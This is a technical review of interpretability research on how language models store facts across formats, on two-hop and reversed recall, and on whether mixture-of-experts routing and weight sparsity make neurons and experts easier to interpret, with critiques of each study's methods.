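A model can learn to retrieve a fact later in one format than in another without storing it separately for each. Elhelo and colleagues treated the model as competent in a format once it could retrieve a quarter of the facts that way, so its grasp of the format could still have been poor. Some formats also require less knowledge than others. One of their multiple-choice questions offers Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia as the capital of France, and a model that merely associates Paris with France will get it right. Facts that the model could first pick out from options became retrievable on time in the other formats, excluding true-or-false questions, in only 3 to 42% of cases.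 For facts that it could first produce unaided, the range was 40 to 90%. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likewise finds that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training, in a consistent order across model families. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a related distinction. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like its training text, and as known if the model can produce it across many equivalent contexts. A model could therefore store a fact once and still fail to retrieve it for some questions.

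Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the log-probability of a right answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format, as they would expect from a shared store. The sum did not fit, because the particular combination of fact and format accounted for 4% of the variance early in training and 23% in the final model. This rules out only one simple kind of shared store, because other kinds can fail the test too. For example, one store might hold two facts, with the odds of a right answer always twenty times better for the stronger fact. The model might then give the right answers probabilities of 99% and 88% in an easy format, and 88% and 27% in a hard one. The gap in log-probability would be 0.12 in the easy format and 1.19 in the hard one, even though the facts are stored the same way.

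### Removing a fact from one format

The masking study looked for the storage itself, in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each pair of a fact and a format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask that selects a small set of neurons and attention heads. The set had to meet three conditions:

- **Necessity.** Switching the set off should reduce the model's probability of the right answer to the level of guessing.
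- **Sufficiency.** The researchers replaced "France" in the prompt with filler such as "xx", so that the model could not tell which country the question was about. They then restored only the selected components to the values they had on the intact prompt. The right answer should return.
- **Specificity.** Neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

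They trained the masks on some wordings and tested them on others. For countries and their official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected set cut accuracy on the target pair by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on every other pair changed by at most 8%. Restoring the set recovered between 69% and slightly over 100% of the accuracy lost to the filler. In the 27-billion-parameter model, which they tested on two relations, switching off the set cut accuracy on the target pair by 10 to 93% and changed accuracy on other pairs by at most 2%.

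The sets for different formats barely overlapped. The researchers had initially kept the sets from sharing components, but the results were similar when they dropped that rule. Without it, the neurons common to two formats made up about 5% of the neurons in the two sets combined, compared with 0.4% for neurons chosen at random from the same layers.

These results count against a design with one store and a separate readout for each format. In that design, damage to the store should remove the fact from every format, and damage to a readout should affect every fact in that readout's format. Elhelo and colleagues found sets whose damage had neither effect.

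However, they had trained the masks to avoid collateral damage, so the search would exclude any shared store. Finding format-specific components therefore does not show that shared ones are absent. Some of the apparent specificity could also come from differences in difficulty. Suppose a shared store supplies a signal of strength 1, and a true-or-false question needs 0.9 of it while a fill-in-the-blank question needs only 0.5. Switching off neurons that supply 0.2 would then break only the true-or-false question, so those neurons would look specific to that format.

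Difficulty can explain why a loss of signal from that store would break the true-or-false question and spare the blank, but it cannot explain the reverse, and the study found specific sets for both kinds of format. A store of many neurons could still produce the whole pattern if each format drew on those neurons in different proportions. That would be something between one copy and several. A useful control would be to run the same search on a network built with a single store and see how specific the masks are.

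Elhelo and colleagues also point out that they did not establish how many sets of parameters encode a fact, within a format or across formats. They suggest repeating the search after excluding the components already found. Their masking study includes only facts that a model reliably gets right in every format, and these are mostly well known. The copying account predicts the most duplicates for well-known facts, so the sample favours that account, but the study cannot test the prediction without obscure facts for comparison.

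The entanglement score in the table is the average of how much of the target's accuracy remains after the removal, how much other facts change, and how much other formats change. The mean score is 0.21 for formats that offer options or a statement to judge, and 0.11 for formats in which the model must produce the answer. Most of that gap comes from negative multiple choice and true-or-false questions, since ordinary multiple choice scores only slightly higher than filling in a blank.

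A model depends less on any one set when it writes out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought). On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the set for the format in use cut Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20 to 72% when it answered directly and by 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging set from a different format cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11 to 31% for reasoned ones. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on the encodings for several formats. This makes sense if a model facing a multiple-choice question first writes a plain sentence about where the landmark is. But the reasoning can run to 200 tokens, which gives any damage more chances to cause a mistake, so the second result is weaker evidence than the first.

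### When a fact is the second step

Two-step questions can lead a network to store a fact twice, because an ordinary transformer cannot return to its early layers once it has found Bob's boss. Wang and colleagues observed this in an eight-layer transformer that they trained on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data included all 40,000 facts individually, and some of them also in two-step combinations.

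At first the model memorised the combinations. In one setting there were 273,600 of these and 40,000 basic facts, so a model that stored everything separately would need 313,600 entries. Storing the basic facts twice would take only 80,000. After training for about 50 times as long as it took to fit the data, the model could answer new combinations almost perfectly. Causal tracing showed that the first lookup happened in the layers up to layer 5 and the second in the layers above.

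But the model made the second copy only for facts that had appeared as the second step of a question in training. It never learned to answer two-step questions about facts that had appeared only on their own, even after two million training steps. A different task confirmed the role of layer order. When the model compared two people's ages, it could look up both at once. It then kept the facts only in the lower layers, and it could compare people who had never appeared in a comparison during training.

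Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, compared an eight-layer transformer with a four-layer one that runs twice and so does the same amount of computation per token. The looped model learned to combine facts that it had never seen combined. The eight-layer model could identify the intermediate entity but never completed the second lookup. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reached a similar conclusion by measuring capacity. The amount that small transformers could learn about two-step questions was consistent with their learning each fact twice, while models that wrote out the intermediate step appeared to need each fact only once. However, probes for the intermediate entity did no better in models that seemed to be combining facts than in models that had memorised the answers.

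If a missing second copy causes the failure, adding one should fix it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tried this in a small model by training the upper layers further on the missing facts, with internal vectors as input instead of words. Performance on the failing questions improved substantially. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, had less success with Llama 3 8B. They taught it invented facts about couples and birthplaces, training only layers 0 to 12 on who married whom and only layers 12 to 24 on who was born where. The model still did no better than chance when asked for the birth city of someone's spouse. Balesni and colleagues add that if layer order were the only obstacle, facts scattered at random should be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50% even without this layer-specific training.

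The two results may differ because the intermediate entity reaches the later layers in a different form. Balesni and colleagues taught the birthplaces with the person's name written in the question. In a two-step question the name never appears, so the later layers must work from the vector the earlier layers produced. A key that matches the name may not match that vector. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* supports this explanation. It tests three looped designs that pass the intermediate entity to the second loop in the same form as an ordinary input word. When trained to predict only the answers, two of the three designs answered nearly all the unseen combinations, while a plain looped model answered almost none. Under ordinary training on every token, even the best design peaked at 78% on average and then declined.

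*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports the same problem in pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on a person's new citizenship, a model names the new country when asked, but its vector at "the country she is a citizen of" usually remains closer to the old country's. Replacing that vector with the model's own representation of the new country raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on two-step questions from between 21 and 28% to about 55%, slightly above its 51% for facts from pretraining. The model could therefore already retrieve the fact needed for the second step, so these failures are not evidence that a copy of that fact was missing.

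Shi also found that the lookup can't start too late in the network. Inserting the right entity into the early and middle layers of an unmodified model restored much of its two-step accuracy, but inserting it into late layers did not. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer. Pretrained models therefore seem to have at most a partial second copy of their facts in the upper layers.

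Some of the difficulty remains even when the model doesn't need to have stored the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models on prompts that contain all the necessary facts. Each prompt gives three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, followed by a question. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, still did not reliably beat random guessing when they had to answer immediately.

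### Facts in reverse

A key-value memory works in one direction. An entry with "France" as its key and "Paris" as its value does not help complete "Paris is the capital of". That requires an entry with "Paris" as the key. A printed phone book has the same limitation. To find the owner of a number, one must either read through the whole book, which is slow for every query, or print a second book sorted by number, which doubles the space.

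A language model trained on "A is B" often cannot complete "B is", a failure researchers call the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of it for a simplified transformer. In that transformer, forward and reverse facts occupy different blocks of one weight matrix, and training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block at zero.

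Other training methods can overcome the curse, but perhaps only by adding the second entry. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. On invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey through Time", this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86% in one model and 45% in another. When the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, accuracy fell to zero, so the models needed training on the reverse lookup. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart. In one model, a probe could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact.

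The behavioural result is stronger than the internal one. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured the vectors just before the answer, when the model is about to produce a name in one case and a film title in the other, so the vectors would differ even if both answers came from one store. They also used a probe that could detect only linear relationships, a limitation they acknowledge.

### Is this copying?

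Two predictions of the copying account hold up reasonably well in dense models. Removing the components behind a fact can remove it from one format only, and a fact learned in one format often fails to appear in others. The account also predicts that copies form where training needs them. This happened in the invented worlds, where a fact got a second copy if training used it as a second step, but not if training merely stated it.

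The evidence for a link to retrieval cost is weaker. None of these experiments imposed a cost on retrieval, and training data could produce the same pattern if a model learns each fact in the formats in which the fact appears. Elhelo and colleagues leave that question open. The comparison and looping experiments come closest to isolating a cost. The network made a second copy of a fact when a query needed it too late to use the original, but not when it could look up both facts at once or run the same layers again. Those experiments used small models and artificial data, and the limited resource was depth.

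Copying also makes the separable unit smaller than the concept a person would want to find. The sets that Elhelo and colleagues found can be removed almost independently of one another, but each supports one fact in one format. Someone who removed the set for open questions about France's capital could get a wrong answer to an open question and conclude that the fact was gone, when the model might still pick Paris from a list or recover it by reasoning step by step.

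## Does using only part of a network at a time make its neurons easier to read?

Mixture-of-experts models, unlike dense ones, use only some of their parameters on each token. In each layer, the router gives every one of the *N* experts a score for the current token, keeps the few with the highest scores and converts those scores into positive weights. The output is

*y* = sum over experts of *g* × *E*(*x*)

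where *x* is the token's vector, *E*(*x*) is an expert's output and *g* is that expert's weight. An expert that the router leaves out has a weight of zero, so the model skips it. Routing sparsity is the number of active experts divided by *N*, and a smaller ratio means sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of 8 experts per layer, a ratio of 0.25. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128, or about 0.06.

Engineers adopted this design to save computation. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason it may also make neurons easier to read. The layer is mathematically the same as a single, very wide feed-forward layer that contains the hidden neurons of all the experts, each multiplied by its expert's weight. Most of these neurons are zero for any given token. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, the wide layer has 16,384 neurons, and if two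 experts are active, at least 12,288 of them are zero. The width gives features more room, and neurons in different experts interfere less often because they are less often active together. The packing account also predicts less overlap here, since storage grows while active computation does not.

### A toy model with a router

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Each number stands for one feature. It is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. An expert multiplies the list *x* by a matrix *W* to squeeze it into *m* numbers, and rebuilds it as

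rebuilt list = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the expert's direction for one feature. Its length is about 1 if the expert fully represents the feature, and 0 if the expert does not represent it at all. The entries of *W*ᵀ*W* are the dot products between directions, so they show which features interfere. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list.

With 20 features to learn, a dense network with six dimensions represented ten of them. Three experts with two dimensions each, one active at a time, represented eight. Any two of the dense network's ten features can interfere, so there are 45 possible interfering pairs. Features in different experts cannot interfere, so if the eight were divided three, three and two, there would be only seven. In a grid of the dot products between features, the interference forms separate blocks, one per expert. Some features within the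 same block still overlapped.

To measure superposition in larger runs, with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, Chaudhari and colleagues calculated

features per dimension = (1/*k*) × sum over experts of *p* × (total squared length of the columns of *W*) / *m*

where *k* is the number of active experts and *p* is how often the router uses each one. The total squared length is roughly the number of features that an expert represents, so a result above 1 means superposition. The dense network had the highest value. The value fell with four experts of five dimensions, fell again with ten experts of two, and was lowest with twenty experts of one.

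This is weaker evidence about routing sparsity than it seems, because the three models differed in the number and size of their experts but had nearly the same routing sparsity. They used 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts. The measure is also ambiguous when several experts are active, because Chaudhari and colleagues describe *p* both as the chance that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average weight. The chances add up to *k*, the number of active experts, so dividing by *k* gives an average. The weights already add up to 1, so dividing by *k* would make the value for the twenty-expert model five times too small. The comparison between the dense network and the four-expert model avoids this problem, because only one expert was active.

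Other runs, with two or three features, did vary routing sparsity by raising the number of experts from one to two or three while keeping the active expert the same size. Most of the experts had less superposition than the dense network, but the total number of parameters had also grown.

### The price of separation

In the runs with equal total parameters, the dense network rebuilt the lists more accurately at every level of feature sparsity. Its loss was lower by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. A network that avoids overlap has to leave some features out, which raises its loss. Routing raises the loss further when two features occur together but different experts represent them, because a network with one active expert can rebuild only one of the two.

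Chaudhari and colleagues describe a theoretical network that avoids both losses by having a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 20 features, of which at most three are present at once, it needs 1,140 experts, and each feature appears in 171 of them. Each expert gives each of its features its own direction, free of interference. But changing a feature throughout the network would require editing all 171 copies. This extreme case of the copying account shows that routing can improve one kind of separability while making another worse.

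Separation lowers accuracy when storage is fixed, but a designer who can easily add storage may get both cleaner features and better predictions. The dense network used all 20 dimensions for every list, while the networks with experts used four or five. In the small runs with equal active parameters, adding experts lowered the average loss.

The separation was also far from complete. In one set of runs, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 1,000 ten-dimensional experts in networks that had to represent 100 features. With ordinary starting weights, 461 of the experts had no feature free of superposition, and another 387 had only one. When every feature mattered equally to the loss, the experts represented all of them in superposition.

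### Single neurons in twelve language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the effect in real language models, six dense and six with experts. They used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 elements of computer code and 10 properties of text, such as whether a token consists of digits. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it.

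They then trained probes that could use only *k* neurons, with *k* between 1 and 64, and for each probe picked the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples of the concept. They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the examples and raises few false alarms. If a concept has its own neuron, a probe with *k* = 1 should score almost as high as one with *k* = 64, whereas if the concept is spread over many neurons, the score should start low and rise with *k*.

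The models with experts scored higher in all four categories. The gap was largest at *k* = 1, where probes on experts often came close to their best score and probes on dense layers did poorly. Models with sparser routing also tended to score higher, and Mixtral-8x7B scored noticeably lower than the sparser Qwen3-30B-A3B. To check whether the experts' advantage came from having more total parameters, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion per token. OLMoE still scored higher, and they conclude that sparse routing is the main cause.

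A high score at *k* = 1 shows that a single neuron can identify a concept, but that neuron may also respond to something else that rarely occurs among the non-examples. The concepts tested are mostly grammar and formatting, and none is a fact like the capital of France, so the results provide little evidence about whether the network stores each fact in its own place.

### How the router can improve a probe's score

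Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, to measure how the expert represents a concept after the router's coarse filtering. But this makes the test easier for experts than for dense layers. Suppose a neuron responds to both digits and French words. If its expert receives digits and punctuation but no French, the neuron will look like a perfect digit detector. An identical neuron in a dense layer would score lower because the test would include French words, and it would respond to them too.

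Filtering can also raise the score without making the neuron easier to read. Half of the original tokens were examples, but that share can change among the tokens that reach one expert. A probe that labels every token an example has an F1 of 0.67 when half the tokens are examples, and 0.95 when 90% are. An expert that receives mostly digits would therefore score well on detecting digits even if its neurons were useless for the task. Herbst and colleagues do not describe rebalancing the tokens after filtering.

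They also report only the best result for each concept, chosen from all the layers of a dense model or all the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts across its 48 layers, while a 36-layer dense model offers only 36 candidates. After filtering, the average Qwen expert has about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, with about 78 of those in the test set. If every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone would raise the best score to about 82% among the 36 dense layers and about 95% among the 6,144 experts. The trend with routing sparsity has the same problem, because Mixtral has only 256 experts to choose from and each gets more test tokens.

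These effects may not account for the whole gap, because they raise scores at every *k* and the gap was largest at *k* = 1. However, the gap would shrink at larger *k* anyway as both kinds of model approached a perfect score, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices control for the filter or the number of candidates. The OLMo comparison has both problems, and its models also differ in width. From the sizes Herbst and colleagues list, OLMoE has about 1,050,000 feed-forward neurons and OLMo-7B about 350,000, so OLMoE has three times as many chances of containing one that scores well.

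A fairer test would score every neuron on all the tokens, counting an expert's neurons as zero whenever the router leaves that expert out, because those are the values the rest of the network receives. Researchers could also keep the filter but apply it to both models, so that the dense neurons are scored only on the tokens that the router sent to the expert. In either case, they should choose the best neuron on one set of tokens, report its score on another, and compare that score with the score from always answering "yes".

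### Experts designed for readable neurons

Yang and colleagues came closer to this test by training eight-layer models to predict the next character in records of chess games. Chess suits this purpose because the position of every piece is known, which gives 768 simple concepts, such as a white knight on a particular square. The researchers read every neuron in the wide layer, recording zeros for those in inactive experts.

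Their coverage score is the average F1 score of the best single neuron for each concept. Their reconstruction score is stricter. It measures how well the full board in new games can be recovered using only neurons that signal a piece on a square with at least 95% precision on training games.

| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
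| Standard experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |

Standard experts beat the dense model on both scores, with the same number of active parameters and almost the same loss. This is better evidence that experts help than the language-model probes gave, because the neurons used for the reconstruction score were selected on one set of games and tested on another.

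MoE-X, Yang and colleagues' own design, changes standard experts in two ways. It uses ReLU inside each expert, which makes many neurons exactly zero, and its router picks the experts it estimates would have the fewest active neurons. Nearly all the improvement over standard experts came from ReLU, which alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. The new router alone raised it to 0.740. Reconstruction therefore depended on which neurons were zero within an expert, as well as on which experts the model skipped. But ReLU did not help the dense model, whose coverage fell to 0.312.

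MoE-X also had a head start, because Yang and colleagues built it from the weights of a trained dense model. When they trained it from scratch, its reconstruction was 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model they had trained for longer, while its coverage was 0.398, slightly above the dense model's 0.377. They argue that training from scratch is unfair to experts, since each one learns from only a quarter of the data when two of eight are active. That is reasonable, but it is still unclear how much of the 0.840 comes from the design. The standard experts may have had the same head start, since their scores are identical to those of MoE-X with both changes removed.

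Width could explain much of the rest. The models with standard experts have 16,384 hidden neurons per layer, and the dense model in the table has 4,096. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues widened a dense model to 8,192 hidden neurons and measured a coverage of 0.53, higher than any score in the table. Training may have differed between the two sets of runs, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the results suggest that experts may help mainly by making a layer wider without much more computation.

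Monet, which another group designed to have many small experts with one meaning each, did worse than the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is how it chooses experts. Monet computes each expert's score from a row score and a column score, so 100 of each can cover 10,000 experts. This saves computation, but experts in the same row share a row score, so the router cannot choose them independently. The comparison may be unfair to Monet because it scores neurons, while Monet's designers aimed for readable experts.

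MoE-X predicted ordinary text about as well as models with standard experts. On a standard web corpus, its smaller version had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for standard experts, and its larger version had a perplexity of 14.8, compared with 15.4. A language model could describe the smaller version's neurons about as accurately as it could describe features extracted from GPT-2 by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to find readable features.

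### Readable neurons can still write to shared space

All these tests looked at neurons inside the experts, before the layer adds its output to the residual stream. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined that output. They trained three kinds of 19-layer model on the same data, with nearly equal computation per token. In the standard mixture-of-experts model, the router picked 38 of 768 tiny experts, each of which could write to all 768 entries of the output vector. In their design, each expert could write to only one entry, which no other expert in that layer used.

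A language model wrote a description of each entry from the passages where its value was highest, then rated how well the description fitted new passages. To penalise vague descriptions, Mankash and colleagues also had it rate a description borrowed from another entry. If the correct description scores *r* and the borrowed one scores *q*, then

specificity = (*r* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

They repeated the test after rotating the output vectors at random, which preserves the information but mixes the entries.

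| Model | Evaluation loss | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard experts | 2.22 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Experts with private outputs | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The standard experts made the best predictions and had the least readable outputs. Their correct descriptions scored an average of 0.630, the highest of the three unrotated models, but borrowed descriptions scored 0.495, so most of the apparent meaning was generic. Rotation made no meaningful difference, so the individual entries were no more readable than arbitrary directions.

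This is consistent with the chess results, because a neuron can respond to a single concept and still write to many entries. The 38 active experts have eight neurons each, so 304 neurons add to the same 768 entries. In a language model the experts share one residual stream, so features that the router keeps apart inside a layer can still interfere once they leave it. Chaudhari and colleagues' toy networks could not show this problem, because their output had a separate slot for every feature.

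A smaller experiment by Mankash and colleagues supports this explanation. The networks had to infer which of 32 hidden causes had produced a pattern of bits. The two designs' routers sorted the inputs by cause about equally well, and their networks predicted equally accurately, but only the design with private outputs clearly separated the causes in its output.

The model with private outputs had a loss about 0.2 higher than the model with standard experts, which corresponds to 22% higher perplexity. Part of that gap may be because the standard model had a third more parameters and used 3% more computation. Mankash and colleagues tested the readability of only one trained model of each kind, all with fewer than 400 million parameters.

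The readable entries also held only part of the model's information about their concepts. After "A right angle is 90", the model with private outputs gave "degrees" a probability of 71.5%. Mankash and colleagues traced the prediction through four entries whose descriptions concerned numbers and measurement. Setting all four to zero lowered the probability only to 67.0%. This effect was much larger than that of zeroing random sets of active entries, but most of the support for the answer came from elsewhere.

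### Removing connections

Another approach leaves the whole network running but removes most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many parts of the network.

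To test this, they wrote 20 simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the equivalent parts of a dense model with the same overall prediction loss. The part that closes strings used two neurons in an early layer. One detected any opening quotation mark, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

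Some units in this circuit responded to one concept across the whole training set, but others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

Even single weights can be readable in such models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and had a language model write a short rule for the tokens whose predictions changed most. They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. The rule also had to work on fresh text.

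By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable description. In the cleanest comparison, between two models with the same architecture trained on the same simple stories, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Weights in dense models usually have smaller effects, which are harder to describe, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no short description that worked.

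Gao and colleagues' method is more like the connection cost in Clune and colleagues' evolved networks than a retrieval cost. In practice it greatly increases the computation needed for retrieval. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They suggest combining zeroed weights with experts, partly to recover some of the lost efficiency.

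## Does each expert cover one recognisable subject?

A router chooses whole experts, and each expert in OLMoE-1B-7B has about 1,000 neurons. Even if each neuron responded to only one concept, an expert could cover hundreds of unrelated concepts. If each expert covered one subject, a person could find a model's medical knowledge in its medical experts and change or remove it there.

Researchers have given four main accounts of what experts do. The first, suggested by the name, is that each expert covers a subject, such as law or biology. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts have narrower jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue that an expert covers a collection of largely unrelated features. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue that routing follows the way the model arranges its activations,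 which need not match any human category.

### Describing an expert in words

Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of experts automatically. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it added most to the residual stream and the words that this addition made more likely. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from these. They then gave another language model the label, ten new passages in which the expert was active and ten in which other experts from the same layer were active, and had it predict which passages fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

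According to these labels, one OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets and another completes chemical names such as "glutamine". One Qwen3-30B-A3B expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. A few experts look more like subject specialists, such as an OLMoE expert for patents and legal documents.

To test whether the labels predict behaviour, the researchers prepared sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. In each sentence, the expert should activate at one word and promote a later one. It was usually among the eight experts that contributed most to the later word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. Neither figure is strong evidence by itself, because OLMoE activates eight of its 64 experts for each token. Being in the top eight therefore means little more than being picked by the router, and a router that chose at random would leave the expert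 out 87.5% of the time. But the router picked experts more often on their own sentences than on those written for others, which suggests that the labels do predict routing.

Another measurement led Herbst and colleagues to reject the idea that experts specialise in broad subjects. They sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of similar words, and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. But finer groups tend to increase this difference for any expert. If an expert promotes only biology words, dividing biology into bees, cells and bones cannot bring it closer to the average. So only the size of the increase is evidence that experts have narrow tasks.

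The labels also describe experts at their most active. If a router sent an expert both computer code and recipes, and code happened to produce larger outputs, the label might mention only code. *RouterInterp* avoids this problem by starting from the router's choices. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the activations, and selected for each expert the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would pick it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The features of an expert with one subject should all fall into one cluster. If features landed in clusters at random, the expected number would be

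50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but far from covering a single subject. For example, one expert responds to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

However, an average of 11 clusters is compatible with many experts having a main subject that accounts for almost half of their most predictive features. An expert with nine features on one subject and eleven scattered at random would average 10.8 clusters. The count also depends on how finely the researchers divide meanings, since anatomy, disease and surgery could form one cluster or three.

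Lasy and colleagues then had a language model describe each expert from its 45 most predictive features and tested how well that description identified passages where the router used that expert.

| Basis of the prediction | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Features that predict the router's choice | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages where the expert adds most, as in Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
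| The 100 tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

These scores are lower than the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues report, but the tests differ. Half the passages in the earlier test were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67, whereas only 15% were positive in this one. In one version of the gpt-oss test, the descriptions picked out 64% of the passages they should have, and 47% of their picks were correct. A description with exactly those results on this test would score about 0.72 if half the passages were positive. The earlier test also accepted a looser fit between label and passage.

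### Load balancing

*RouterInterp* gives two reasons why a router might group code with spices. One is the packing argument: features that rarely occur together interfere little inside one expert. The other is load balancing. Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Developers therefore usually add a penalty to the training loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, use a common form:

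penalty = *n* × sum over experts of *f* × *P*

Here *n* is the number of experts, *f* is the fraction of tokens an expert receives, and *P* is the average probability the router assigns to that expert.

Suppose a layer has eight experts, with one active per token, and the router is nearly certain of every choice. If a batch of training text is entirely medical, the penalty is 8 when the router sends every token to one medical expert and 1 when it spreads the tokens evenly, so the penalty pushes the router to divide medicine among all eight experts. If the batch instead has equal amounts of text from eight subjects, giving each subject its own expert also produces a penalty of 1.

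Large batches do not necessarily solve the problem. OLMoE was trained on batches of four million tokens, which must include many subjects, but the penalty was computed separately for small parts of each batch. Wang, Bhagia and Min explain that each part may contain only a few documents.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick model this effect by treating each token's vector as a shared part plus a part that varies between tokens. They prove, for a simplified router, that minimising the penalty stops the shared part from affecting the router's choices. In a small batch of medical text, the shared part could well include the fact that the text is medical. The routers in later layers of gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a penalty, suppressed the direction of the shared part, while the routers in Trinity-Mini, which was balanced without a penalty, did not. But the two models also differ in other ways,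 including the algorithm that updated their weights.

### Routing and the geometry of activations

The usual router is linear: it multiplies a token's vector *h* by a matrix *R* to get one score per expert. For two tokens,

difference in scores = *R* × (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

If two vectors are nearly the same, their scores are too, and the router will usually pick the same experts, though a small change can reverse the order of two nearly tied experts. Different vectors can also produce similar scores. A layer has far fewer experts than its vectors have entries, so many differences between vectors don't affect the scores. In the middle layers of five models, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, and so did some tokens with different vectors.

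This result is compatible with the other accounts, because a linear router could produce medical experts if the model gave all medical tokens similar vectors. But the result shows that explaining an expert's role requires explaining why the model gives certain tokens similar vectors.

The vectors are often not arranged the way people would expect. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 mathematics competition questions through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most used experts until the list covered 80% of the routing. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both, divided by the number on at least one.

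When different models solved the same question, the lists overlapped by about 60%. The overlap was about the same when one model solved different questions, and much higher when one model solved the same question twice. Expert use therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved. This makes it unlikely that each expert handles a particular kind of mathematical problem. It is weaker evidence against experts that specialise in broad subjects, because every question was in the same subject. The 60% figure also needs a baseline, because two random lists that each contained three quarters of the experts would overlap by the same amount.

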